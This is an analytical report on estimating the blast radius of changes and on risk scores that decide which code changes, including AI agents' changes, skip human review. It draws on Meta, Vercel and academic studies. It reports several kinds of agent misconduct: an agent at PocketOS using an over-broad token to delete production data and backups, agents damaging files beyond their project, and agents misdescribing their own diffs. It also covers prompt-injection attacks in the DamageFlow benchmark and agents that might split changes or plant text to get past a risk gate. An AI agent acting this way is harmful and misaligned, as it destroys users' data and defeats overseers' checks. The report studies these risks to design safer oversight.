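| Total | | | | 175 |

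Invoicing accounts for a third of the total, although it is two steps away from the change and Pricing itself can recover in seconds. Without the recovery factors, the total would be 90 and Invoicing's share would be a sixth.

The total is right only if the wrong rate harms every service it can reach, so it is closer to a worst case than to an average. It also applies only to this type of fault. If the new setting made Pricing crash instead, Checkout would stop taking orders and Invoicing would have no wrong bills to send. The shop would lose sales, but there would be little to correct afterwards. The dependency graph is the same in both cases, so someone still has to think about how the change might go wrong.

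### DamageFlow and the need for a rehearsal

Another way to find out what an agent's actions affect is to run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of systems such as email, document stores and code repositories. DamageFlow, the benchmark behind the damage score in *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses this method. An attacker plants malicious instructions where the agent will read them, for example in a document or a tool's description. A program then compares the sandbox's state before and after the attack, and scores what the agent did regardless of how the agent explained it.

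The four parts of DamageFlow's Blast Radius Score (sensitivity, impact, spread and recovery cost) roughly match the quantities in the worked example, with sensitivity in place of importance. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) also proposes grading agents' actions by severity instead of recording only whether an attack succeeded.

DamageFlow scores effects that have already occurred, so a company that wanted to use the score as a forecast would have to test the change first. It could let the agent work in a copy of the real system, record its actions, score the resulting state, and repeat the actions in the real system only if the score was low enough. Replaying the recorded actions would be safer than running the agent again, since it might act differently the second time. The company would also have to extend the score, which counts only unauthorised effects. For example,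 the score would miss the error if an agent was told to change a tax rate and set the wrong one.

Rehearsing a change on a copy of the system can find effects that a graph lacks, because the software runs. But the copy has to resemble the original closely, and copying a whole production system, with its data and traffic, is expensive. The sandbox also has to imitate outside services, such as a payment provider, and the imitation may accept a request that the real service would reject.

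### What these methods miss

Unrecorded dependencies are the most obvious gap. In the shop, an employee might have written a script that copies tax rates straight from Pricing's database every night. If the script never calls Pricing, tracing won't show it, and the total of 175 will be too low. Dependencies outside the company are even harder to find. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) warned that cloud providers usually don't reveal what their own services rely on, so a company might pay two providers as a precaution without knowing that both depend on the same third one.

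A graph also cannot show which of the services it lists will break. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, a change triggered an existing fault in software that had been running normally. A graph could have shown that the change would reach the proxies, but not that they would fail. A rehearsal might have revealed the failure if the copy included the right version of the proxy and the right settings. Without a rehearsal, caution means assuming that anything the change reaches may fail, which makes almost every global change look dangerous.

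Credentials can connect systems that have no other link. The agent that deleted production data at PocketOS found an access token created for managing web domains. According to the company's founder, the token allowed any operation, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single call. No call graph or service map would have shown a link between web domains and the customer database. To find these links, a company has to list what each credential can do and which credentials an agent can read, including those in files unrelated to its task.

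Many actions also leave no diff to analyse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, for example to system files or passwords. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool, then deleted the file along with the access tokens it contained. The study found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a command would do to the files. Because the study only covers cases where something went wrong, the 42% is not an estimate of how often agents stray outside their projects.

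For such actions, a gate may have little information beyond the tool's name and description. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these marks are only advisory under the standard, so a gate can't assume they are correct. The paper also describes small models trained to ask for confirmation before risky calls. A model that had not seen the marks learned to react to the names of particular tools, and was much less likely to ask before risky calls to new tools.

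### Limiting the reach instead

A company can avoid some of these problems by limiting what a change can affect. These limits also make the blast radius easier to estimate, though narrow permissions, staged rollouts and tested undo procedures each change the estimate in a different way.

Narrow permissions cap the estimate. If the agent in the shop can edit only Catalogue's settings, a mistake can reach only Catalogue and Reporting, which have a combined harm of 25 in the table. Calculating this cap doesn't require predicting what the agent will do, but the cap will be wrong if the graph is missing a dependency. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends layered limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. According to the paper, such a sandbox allowed the coding agent Codex CLI to offer a fully automatic mode.

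Splitting up infrastructure has a similar effect. HashiCorp recommends several smaller configurations that engineers can apply separately, rather than one very large one. Since the destroy command removes only what is in its state file, a separate state file for the production database would have prevented a cleanup elsewhere from deleting it.

Permissions that are too narrow stop the agent from doing its job. DamageFlow includes a protective system, BlastGuard, that works out the fewest permissions a user's request needs and checks each action that would change something. In the 80-scenario pilot, it reduced the damage from attacks but also lowered the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks to 87.5%. A company might accept that loss for an agent that can access payments but not for one that edits documentation.

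A staged rollout doesn't change the possible reach, but it reduces how much of that reach a fault harms if someone notices the fault early. Suppose the shop tries the new tax rate on 1% of customers, and harm is proportional to the number of customers affected. If the shop notices a wrong rate at that stage, the harm is 1.75 instead of 175. If it has only an 80% chance of noticing, the expected harm of a wrong rate is 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × 175 = 36.4, about a fifth of the original total.

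Shrinking the first stage to 0.5% of customers would lower this only to 35.7, while raising the chance of noticing to 90% would lower it to 19.1. Better checks therefore help much more here than a smaller first stage. The calculation also fails when harm does not grow with the number of customers. If the first 1% of requests corrupt a database that everyone shares, the damage is complete before the second stage begins.

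Being able to undo a change lowers its recovery factor. If the shop held every invoice for an hour before sending it, and noticed the wrong rate within that hour, Invoicing's factor would fall from 4 to 1 and the total from 175 to 130. When an update will replace a database, AWS suggests taking a snapshot first and restoring it to the new database. Orders that arrive after the snapshot would still be missing, so the factor should stay above 1.

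A company should lower the factor only for an undo it has tested. PocketOS's founder said that the cloud provider, Railway, had stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, so the agent deleted both at once. An estimate that counted those backups would have been far too optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours to more cases. Where that policy applies, a mistaken deletion can be reversed for two days, even if the agent had permission to make it and nobody was watching.

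## What happened when risk scores decided which changes need a reviewer?

Tests on past data show how well a score ranks changes, but not what happens once a company acts on the ranking. For example, authors may rework a diff to get it past the gate. Meta and Vercel have published results from four deployments, which differ mainly in what they were compared against.

| Deployment | What the score or label decided | Comparison | Outcome measured |
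|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's code freeze, winter 2023 | Which diffs could land without a special reason | The previous winter | Incidents |
| Meta's RADAR, 2026 | Which diffs could land without a human reviewer | Diffs outside RADAR | Reverts and incidents |
| Vercel's trial, 2026 | Which pull requests could merge without a human reviewer | Low-risk pull requests that people reviewed by choice | Reverts |
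| Meta's extra-reviewer trial, 2026 | Which diffs got an additional reviewer | Equally risky diffs, assigned at random | Review behaviour |

A revert is a change that undoes one that has already landed. Reverts are more common than incidents, so they are easier to compare, but engineers sometimes revert a harmless change as a precaution.

### Landing more code during a freeze

Ordinary peer review continued during Meta's code freezes. The risk model determined only whether an author could land a diff straight away or first had to give a reason and, in some cases, get an expert's approval.

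The first major test ran for three days in July 2023 and used a model that scored files instead of whole diffs. Mockus and colleagues report that the model gated 26% of diffs. Authors landed about a third of those by choosing an accepted reason, so 17% of all diffs had to wait until the window closed. Traffic reached a record during the test. Mockus and colleagues write in one place that there were no SEVs and in another that there were no major ones, but three days is too short to conclude much from either claim.

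By the winter freeze, which ran with breaks from mid-November 2023 into January, Meta was scoring whole diffs. The model gated 16% of all diffs. Their authors could land a gated diff by giving a reason, and they did so for 5.7% of all diffs, which left about 10% held back. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more diffs landed, SEVs fell by 52%, and the cost of dealing with them fell by 47%. SEVs per landed diff therefore fell by about two-thirds (0.48 / 1.42 = 0.34).

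Better selection of diffs probably can't explain all of that fall. Suppose the earlier freeze had held back diffs at random, and the new model held back 60.8% of the ones that would have caused SEVs. SEVs per landed diff would then have fallen to (1 − 0.608) / (1 − 0.103) = 0.44 of the earlier rate, a drop of 56%, compared with the actual 66%. Both assumptions favor the model, which reached 60.8% on past data only by flagging 27.3% of diffs. Better testing, more careful authors or luck could account for the rest of the fall.

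With only one earlier winter for comparison, nobody can separate these explanations. The result makes it unlikely that loosening the freeze caused a large rise in SEVs. It is weaker evidence that the score prevented any, partly because authors could land the held-back diffs later. Meta also says that during a 2024 partner event it landed over 10,000 changes it would once have frozen, with "minimal production impact", but it gives no count of incidents.

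### RADAR, stage by stage

Waiving review is a bigger step than loosening a freeze. Meta took it because reviewers were falling behind. The number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. In May 2026 they described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some diffs land without a human reviewer. Most diffs must pass through five stages, and a failure along the way sends the diff to a person:

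1. RADAR checks who or what wrote the diff. Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, people have rarely rejected or reverted them, and enough of them have landed to judge by. It also has a daily limit, between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Human authors qualify through their role and their team's on-call duties.
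2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and anything that requires additional reviews. For people's diffs, RADAR also checks automated test results and looks for blocked phrases and file types.
3. RADAR compares the Diff Risk Score with a threshold. This is typically P50 for runbooks with a strong safety record, P20 for other AI-written diffs and P5 for diffs that people wrote.
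4. A language model reads the code. It looks for safe edits, such as reformatting or added tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security holes. It accepts the diff only if every edit falls into a safe category, it finds no warning signs, and it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
5. An AI-written diff then lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land the diff at once and have someone review it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review too.

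RADAR skips scoring and the language model's review in one case. When a program makes the same edit across many files, such as replacing an outdated function call, people approve the edit once, and RADAR then accepts every diff the program produces.

The threshold is ten times looser for a trusted runbook than for an engineer. This probably reflects the kind of work more than trust in the author, because a runbook repeats the same narrow type of edit, while an engineer's diff could make any kind of change.

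The diff's own risk score is only one part of the process. The check on a runbook's record works much like a planning-time label, since Meta knows whether that type of task qualifies before the agent writes any code. One organisation within Meta set such a loose threshold for bots' diffs that the score effectively filtered out nothing, and relied on the language model instead. RADAR uses lists of excluded code, rather than an estimate of blast radius, to keep diffs away from some of the places where a fault would do the most damage.

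### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Its diffs were reverted at one-third the rate of other diffs and caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Differences this large in a sample this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. Adams and colleagues don't report the number of incidents, but if other diffs still caused them at Meta's 2023 rate of 0.17%, RADAR's diffs would have caused about 18.

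The denominator of these rates is every diff that RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not land, but it is not entirely clear which incidents the researchers counted. If they counted only incidents from diffs that RADAR landed, the incident rate per landed diff would be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs, and the revert rate would be just over half. If they also counted incidents from diffs that RADAR passed on to people, the rates partly reflect code that people reviewed.

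### How much of the gap is selection?

RADAR chooses the diffs least likely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer incidents than other diffs no matter who reviews them. The earlier test by Abreu and colleagues suggests how large this effect is. With normal review, the lowest-scoring half of their diffs contained 11.5% of the incidents, so a diff from that half was about a quarter as likely to cause an incident as the average diff, and about an eighth as likely as one from the riskier half. Sorting by score alone could therefore have given RADAR's diffs an incident rate between an eighth and a quarter of the rate for the rest.

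RADAR's other filters would have to account for a further six- to twelvefold difference to reach one-fiftieth, which seems plausible. Deleting unused code or adding a test rarely breaks a live service, runbooks that cause incidents are dropped, and the fixed rules exclude some of the most sensitive code. The stricter P5 and P20 thresholds would also widen the gap.

The ratio could look this good even if waiving review did harm. Suppose low-risk diffs cause 2 incidents per 100,000 when people review them, and all other diffs cause 200. If the company stops reviewing the low-risk diffs and their incident rate doubles to 4 per 100,000, it is still only one-fiftieth of the rate for the others. The company might accept this, because it would mean only about seven extra incidents over 331,720 diffs, but it would need to know that it was accepting more incidents in exchange for less review.

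A footnote in the paper addresses the effect of waiving review more directly. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. If they were right, waiving review did not cause those incidents. Their judgement is hard to check without the number of incidents or the criteria they used.

Adams and colleagues also conclude that safety stayed stable when Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50. Their evidence is the same pair of ratios for all 535,290 diffs, and they give no separate figures for before and after the threshold changed. The newly admitted diffs between P25 and P50 could have a much higher incident rate than the safest quarter while the overall ratio still looked good. A company setting its own threshold needs the incident rate for each band.

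Similar problems affect figures from other companies. According to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, a team at the software company Intercom lets AI approve more than 19% of its pull requests, and engineers there reverted 0.53% of AI-written code but 5.39% of human-written code. These rates compare code by who wrote it rather than who reviewed it, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom gives part of the credit to small changes and quick rollbacks. Its code reaches production an average of 12 minutes after merging.

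The open-source machine-learning library PyTorch has adopted a more limited version of RADAR. In its May 2026 plan, PyTorch (2026) restricts automatic approval to changes by maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system, called GreenLight, now approves maintainers' pull requests. Because PyTorch already trusts these authors to judge such changes, it loses less by skipping a second person's review.

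### The "330% reduction" in time

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may have divided the difference by the shorter time instead of the longer one. In that case, if a typical RADAR diff closed in 1 hour, a human-reviewed diff would take 4.3 hours, and the reduction would be 3.3 / 4.3, or 77%. If they meant that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%.

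Selection also affects this number, because simple diffs tend to close quickly even when people review them. The paper describes its method as similar to difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. That could remove some of the bias, but the researchers don't publish the model they used. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time diffs spent waiting for review and under review, which is at least mathematically possible.

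### Vercel's trial

Vercel compared low-risk changes with other low-risk changes, which removes much of the selection problem. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Every pull request used to need a person's approval, but reviewers approved more than half without a comment and 18% in under five minutes.

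A language model, Gemini, now reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to payments, security, stored data or infrastructure count as high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, tests, documentation or features that are switched off count as low risk. Two fixed rules override the model. Any pull request that changes 100 or more files is high risk, and changes to certain protected files always need human review.

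The model has to quote lines from the diff before it labels a change, and if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it chooses low. This prevents a reassuring title from deciding the label. But the danger of a change like Cloudflare's one-value edit lies mostly outside the diff, so the model may find little to quote. It labelled 93% of pull requests affecting data integrity and 92% of those affecting security as high risk, and the other 7% and 8% as low.

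Vercel introduced the labels in three phases. At first, the model labelled pull requests without affecting how people worked, while the team refined the model's instructions for about three weeks. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. Finally, low-risk pull requests no longer needed a reviewer. The company had decided beforehand to stop the trial if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if the team came to oppose it.

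| Low-risk pull requests | Number | Reverted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped review | 671 | 0 | 0% |
| Reviewed by choice | 513 | 2 | 0.39% |

For the group that skipped review, Vercel gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the true revert rate, using the Wilson interval, a standard method. With no reverts among *n* changes, the 95% bound is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which here is 0.57%. For the reviewed group, the 95% interval for the true revert rate is 0.1% to 1.4%. The results are consistent both with review making no difference and with skipping it raising the revert rate fivefold, from 0.1% to just over 0.5%. If the two groups had identical rates, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

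The reviewed group was not a random sample either. Engineers could always ask for a review, and they probably did more often when they felt unsure. If so, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, which would hide some of the harm from skipping review. But 70% of these voluntary reviews produced no comments, so many may have been routine.

Even so, this comparison is much better than one with all other changes. Before the trial, the repository's overall revert rate was 1.7%, more than four times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes. If Vercel had compared its unreviewed changes with that figure, most of the apparent benefit would have come from choosing low-risk changes.

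One rollback during the trial followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had correctly labelled the change high risk, but the person who reviewed it didn't find the problem, and approved and merged it. Review can therefore fail to stop a change that was correctly labelled, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

Vercel expected people to review risky changes better once they had fewer easy ones to read. Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the time to a first review on large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but the tool had started posting a warning on these changes, which may have prompted reviewers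 to look for security concerns.

Vercel makes the agent that approves the pull requests, and its staff ran the trial and wrote the account. The stopping rules make it harder to explain away a bad result, but they don't correct for the small sample. The thresholds were also loose, because the revert rate could have tripled without ending the trial.

### Meta's randomised trial

Of the four deployments, only Meta's extra-reviewer trial assigned changes at random. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues took the riskiest 5% of diffs by Diff Risk Score, excluding configuration changes. They sent 7,981 diffs through the usual review and 7,813 through a new process. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in everything else, including unmeasured risks.

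In the new process, the system assigned an additional reviewer who had recently worked with the author or on the files. If the author tried to land the diff without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer, a warning appeared. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, or clear the risk flag by reducing the blast radius with a safe way to roll back the change, such as an off switch.

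| Measure | Difference from usual review |
|---|---|
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments of 200 characters or more | +9.0% |
| All comments | +6.2% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.6% |
| Versions of the diff | +4.9% |
| Reviewers' time at the company | +2.2% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +1.0% |
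| Time from publishing to landing | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No clear difference |

These are relative differences. For example, if authors abandoned 10% of diffs under the usual process, they would abandon 11.3% under the new one. The new process clearly changed what people did, and it took almost no extra time. It is less clear whether reviews became more thorough, because reviewers wrote 6% more comments but spent only 1% more time reading. The researchers tested the reviewer and the warning together, so they can't tell which of the two mattered.

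The results also don't show whether the process prevented any incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that comments and reviewing time are only indirect measures of quality, and that a lower final score is a model's output rather than an observed reduction in harm.

The trial may have been large enough to detect a big effect on incidents. In Abreu and colleagues' 2023 data, the riskiest 5% of diffs caused incidents about 0.9% of the time. At that rate, the diffs in each group of the trial would have caused about 70 incidents without the new process. The trial would then have had a good chance of detecting a 40% to 45% reduction in incidents, but not a 10% reduction. The trial's researchers report no incident counts and leave the link to longer-term outcomes for future work.

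A second trial, on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%, compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. Reviewers recommended by the better method commented 9.9% more and accepted 7.8% more diffs, but the method made no clear difference to how many diffs ended up below the risk threshold.

Neither trial tested what happens when a company removes a reviewer from its safest diffs. A company could find out by sending a random half of the diffs that pass every automatic check to a human reviewer anyway, then comparing incidents between the two halves. Incidents among such diffs are so rare that the test would have to be very large. If RADAR's diffs cause incidents at a fiftieth of Meta's 2023 rate, each half would need roughly 700,000 diffs for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. At its peak of 25,000 reviews a day, with about 60% approved, RADAR could supply both halves in just over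 three months. Vercel could compare reverts instead, which are more common, but it would still need about 6,300 low-risk pull requests in each half, or around seven months of everything its largest repository receives.

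## Do risk scores built on people's changes work for agents' changes?

The published tests of Meta's Diff Risk Score used diffs from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were widely used. RADAR now uses a later version of the score to help decide which agent-written diffs can land without review, but Adams and colleagues don't report how accurate it is for those diffs alone. A score built on people's changes should work for agents' changes only to the extent that its predictors relate to risk in the same way for both.

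### What each predictor means for an agent

| Predictor | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|
| Author's earlier changes | Very little, since the count depends on how the company sets up accounts |
| Author's time at the company | Nothing; an agent knows what its model, instructions and files supply |
| Time of day | Agents don't get tired, but the hour may show whether anyone is around to notice a fault |
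| Whether the change fixes a defect | The same as for a person, if the model can tell what the change is for |
| Lines changed | Much the same as for a person, but typical sizes differ between agents |
| Files and folders changed | Much the same as for a person, though an agent can search them all quickly |
| Earlier incidents in the file | The same as for a person, because this describes the code and not the author |
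| Recent edits to the file | Less than for a person, if agents edit most files every week |

The author's experience is the most problematic input. In the simplified model used earlier, a 99-line bug fix scored 0.38 when its author had made 49 previous changes. Suppose an agent writes the same diff. If all the company's agents share one account with 100,000 previous changes, the score falls to 0.12. If every session gets a new account, it rises to 0.57. A shared account also keeps its history when the vendor replaces the model behind it.

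Many agents commit under a person's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by searching for both its account and the notes it adds to commit messages. Searching for the account alone found only 3.3% of them. For most of the others, a risk model would treat the developer's experience as the agent's.

A model can also misclassify the purpose of an agent's change. Horikawa, Li and colleagues found in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code's typical commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for people's messages in the same repositories. Longer messages give keyword rules more chances to match by accident. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) report that the keyword "auth" matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their messages. This roughly doubled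 the apparent difference between the reasons for modifying agents' code and the reasons for modifying people's code.

The size and spread of a change are safer predictors, but their scale needs checking. Horikawa and colleagues found that the median commit changed 60 lines for Claude Code, 26 for GitHub Copilot and 21 for people, so a limit that suits Copilot would stop many more of Claude Code's commits. Adams and colleagues report that significant lines of code per diff landed by people at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, so a model trained on older diffs may have the wrong scale even for people's changes.

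A company could leave information about a change's author out of the model. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* did so, partly for privacy reasons, and still reported good results at Prime Video. It gives no separate results for commits by agents.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Much of the research on agents' changes uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes a version with 456,535 pull requests, collected up to June 2025. *AIDev* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a later version with 932,791.

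In popular projects, maintainers accepted a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. But the published shares count still-undecided pull requests in the total, which lowers the figures for some agents more than others. The last column excludes undecided pull requests.

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, out of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
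| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

The gap between Cursor and people shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12, though the Cursor sample has only 144 pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined a larger sample of 11,048 closed agent pull requests and found that 6,774 (61%) were merged.

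Whether a pull request is accepted is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. According to research cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most of agents' rejected pull requests were abandoned, duplicated other work, or failed builds or tests. Rejected changes also never reach production. To set a gate, a company needs to know what happens after changes are merged.

Khosravani and Mockus compared how often developers reverted agents' and people's commits in the same projects, and the results varied by agent. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. For Aider, another coding agent, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Developers reverted OpenHands's commits more often than people's, at 1.38% and 1.03%.

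The evidence on later defects conflicts. Khosravani and Mockus looked at files in which a person later fixed a bug and checked who had made the commit just before the fix. Agents had made it only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share of all commits would predict. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's, or slightly less likely, to contain a commit that introduced a bug.

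By contrast, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. Xia and Miller found that developers changed agents' lines about as soon as people's overall, but changed them to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate. Rahman and colleagues summarise both studies.

Part of the disagreement may come from who makes the fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent that wrote the pull request. Khosravani and Mockus counted only fixes by people, so their method would miss these fixes and make agents look safer. Rahman and colleagues found that the result on defect fixes also depended on the keyword rules used to classify the purpose of each later change.

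The kind of work also differs. Fixes made up 27% of Devin's pull requests but 46% of the commits it made directly, among those whose purpose Khosravani and Mockus could classify. A company therefore can't multiply every agent's score by one of these figures. Most of the data also comes from 2025, and the agents have improved considerably since then.

No published study appears to have tested a defect or incident predictor separately on agents' changes. The closest is *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which used simple features, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict review effort on 33,707 agent pull requests. Its model reached an AUC of 0.96, and the top 20% of its ranking contained 69% of the pull requests that took the most effort to review. This is good evidence that simple features are still useful for prediction when an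 agent is the author. But a change that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous, such as a one-line change to a global setting.

### Small risks at high volume

RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day. Suppose a company's agents land that many changes a day without review, and each has a probability *p* of causing an incident. The expected number of incidents a day is 25,000*p*. If the changes cause incidents independently, the chance of at least one incident that day is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25,000.

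| Risk per change | Incidents per day | Days with at least one | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17%, Meta's rate in 2023 | 42.5 | Almost all | 15,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 913 |
| 0.0034%, one-fiftieth of Meta's rate | 0.85 | 57% | 310 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 9 |

Even at one-fiftieth of Meta's 2023 rate, this company would have an incident on more than half of all days. To have only one a month, it would need a risk per change below one in 750,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 2.25 million changes without an incident, or three months at 25,000 changes a day.

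These totals aren't an argument against agents if people would otherwise have made the same changes at the same risk, but agents also make changes that nobody would have had time for. Li and colleagues describe a developer who opened 164 pull requests in three days with agents, after opening 176 in three years without them. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026.

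High volume can also shift a percentile-based threshold. A P50 gate passes half of all diffs, however many there are. If agents start submitting many risky diffs and the company recalculates its percentiles, the cut-off rises, and diffs that would have needed a reviewer last month now pass. A cut-off set at a fixed probability would avoid this if the scores are accurate probabilities.

### Errors that repeat

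Agents that share a model, a prompt and a set of tools can make the same mistake many times, so their failures aren't independent. Changing vendors may not prevent this. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) examined Python functions written by three models from different developers. All three very often included inputs that the function never used, apparently copied from the function's description. That fault is usually harmless, but a more serious one could appear across models in the same way.

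The surrounding code can also lead several agents to make the same error. *Comment Traps* (2025) put faulty code in files as comments, which programs ignore when they run, and found that AI coding assistants then wrote more defective code. Agents working in the same repository might all read the same bad example.

Repeating the same error across many changes can leave the average failure rate unchanged but make failures much harder to anticipate. If a company makes 25,000 changes a day and one in 100,000 is faulty, it has a faulty change every four days on average when the faults are independent. If the faults come in batches of 100, it has a batch about every 400 days. The company may see no failures for a year and then have 100 changes fail at once, possibly in services meant to back each other up.

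A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A standard formula estimates how many independent changes a record is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of changes, *m* the size of each batch, and ρ the correlation between outcomes in the same batch. If 1,000 changes come in batches of 50 and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 170 independent changes. If none of them causes an incident, the rough upper bound on the incident rate is 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent changes.

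When Rahman and colleagues treated lines of code as independent, they found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, they found this in only three comparisons, which is no more than chance would produce.

An AI reviewer may also share the errors of the agent that wrote the change. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's own review bot made 91% of the bot reviews of Copilot's pull requests. They warn that a reviewer and a coding agent from the same provider could have the same blind spots, but they didn't measure this.

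### Changes that lower the score without lowering the risk

If a company rewards an agent for getting changes past a gate, the agent may learn to do whatever lowers the risk score, whether or not it makes the change safer. This can happen without intent to deceive. Meta's coding agent RACER already revises a diff when a build or test fails. If Meta added a risk score to that loop, RACER would tend to end up with diffs that score low.

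Splitting a change is one way to lower its score. The 99-line bug fix in three files scored 0.38. If it is split into three 33-line diffs, one per file, each diff scores 0.21. If the messages also don't mention a bug fix, and the model relies on those messages, each score drops to 0.14. A gate at 0.3 would stop the original but pass all three parts, although together they make the same edits. Vercel's rule that 100 or more files require a reviewer has the same weakness, since two pull requests of 50 files each would avoid it. Splitting alone isn't a sign of manipulation, because small changes are good engineering practice.

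None of the studies described here shows agents gaming a risk score in this way. There is some evidence that people respond to risk scores. In Meta's randomised trial, more diffs ended up below the high-risk threshold under the new process, though they may not have been any safer.

Language-model classifiers also read text that has no effect when the program runs, such as comments, titles and descriptions, and this text can mislead them. That text can be wrong by accident. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own diffs in pull requests. An author could also write the text to make a change look safe, or to give the classifier instructions.

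Horikawa and colleagues' results suggest how much a model can depend on the text that accompanies a code change. They used CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to train classifiers to tell agents' commits from people's. The AUC was 0.852 with the commit message alone, 0.846 with the message and the diff, and 0.589 with the diff alone. Predicting risk is a different task, but the model that Meta tested on its 2023 incidents also received each diff's title and test plan.

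Vercel requires its classifier to quote lines from the diff. This protects less against a misleading comment than against a misleading title, because the comment is part of the diff. A company could also score each change twice, once with its comments and description and once without, and have a person review it if the two scores differ widely.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Retraining on agents' changes is the most direct remedy. Hesamolhokama and colleagues note that defect models lose accuracy over time even on people's commits, so the models need retraining anyway. The nearest evidence for agents comes from Horikawa and colleagues' authorship classifiers. A text-based classifier not trained on Claude Code's commits reached an AUC of only 0.524 on them, barely better than guessing. Another classifier's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's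 commits used a standard template. Training on a longer history helped with Claude Code but not with Copilot. A risk model could be similarly inaccurate on each new agent's changes, so a company would need to keep testing it as well as retraining it.

Retraining also requires knowing which changes agents wrote. At the thresholds that Horikawa and colleagues chose, at most a third of the commits that a classifier attributed to agents were actually written by agents. The researchers recommend recording authorship when the agent commits, which is much easier than working it out later.

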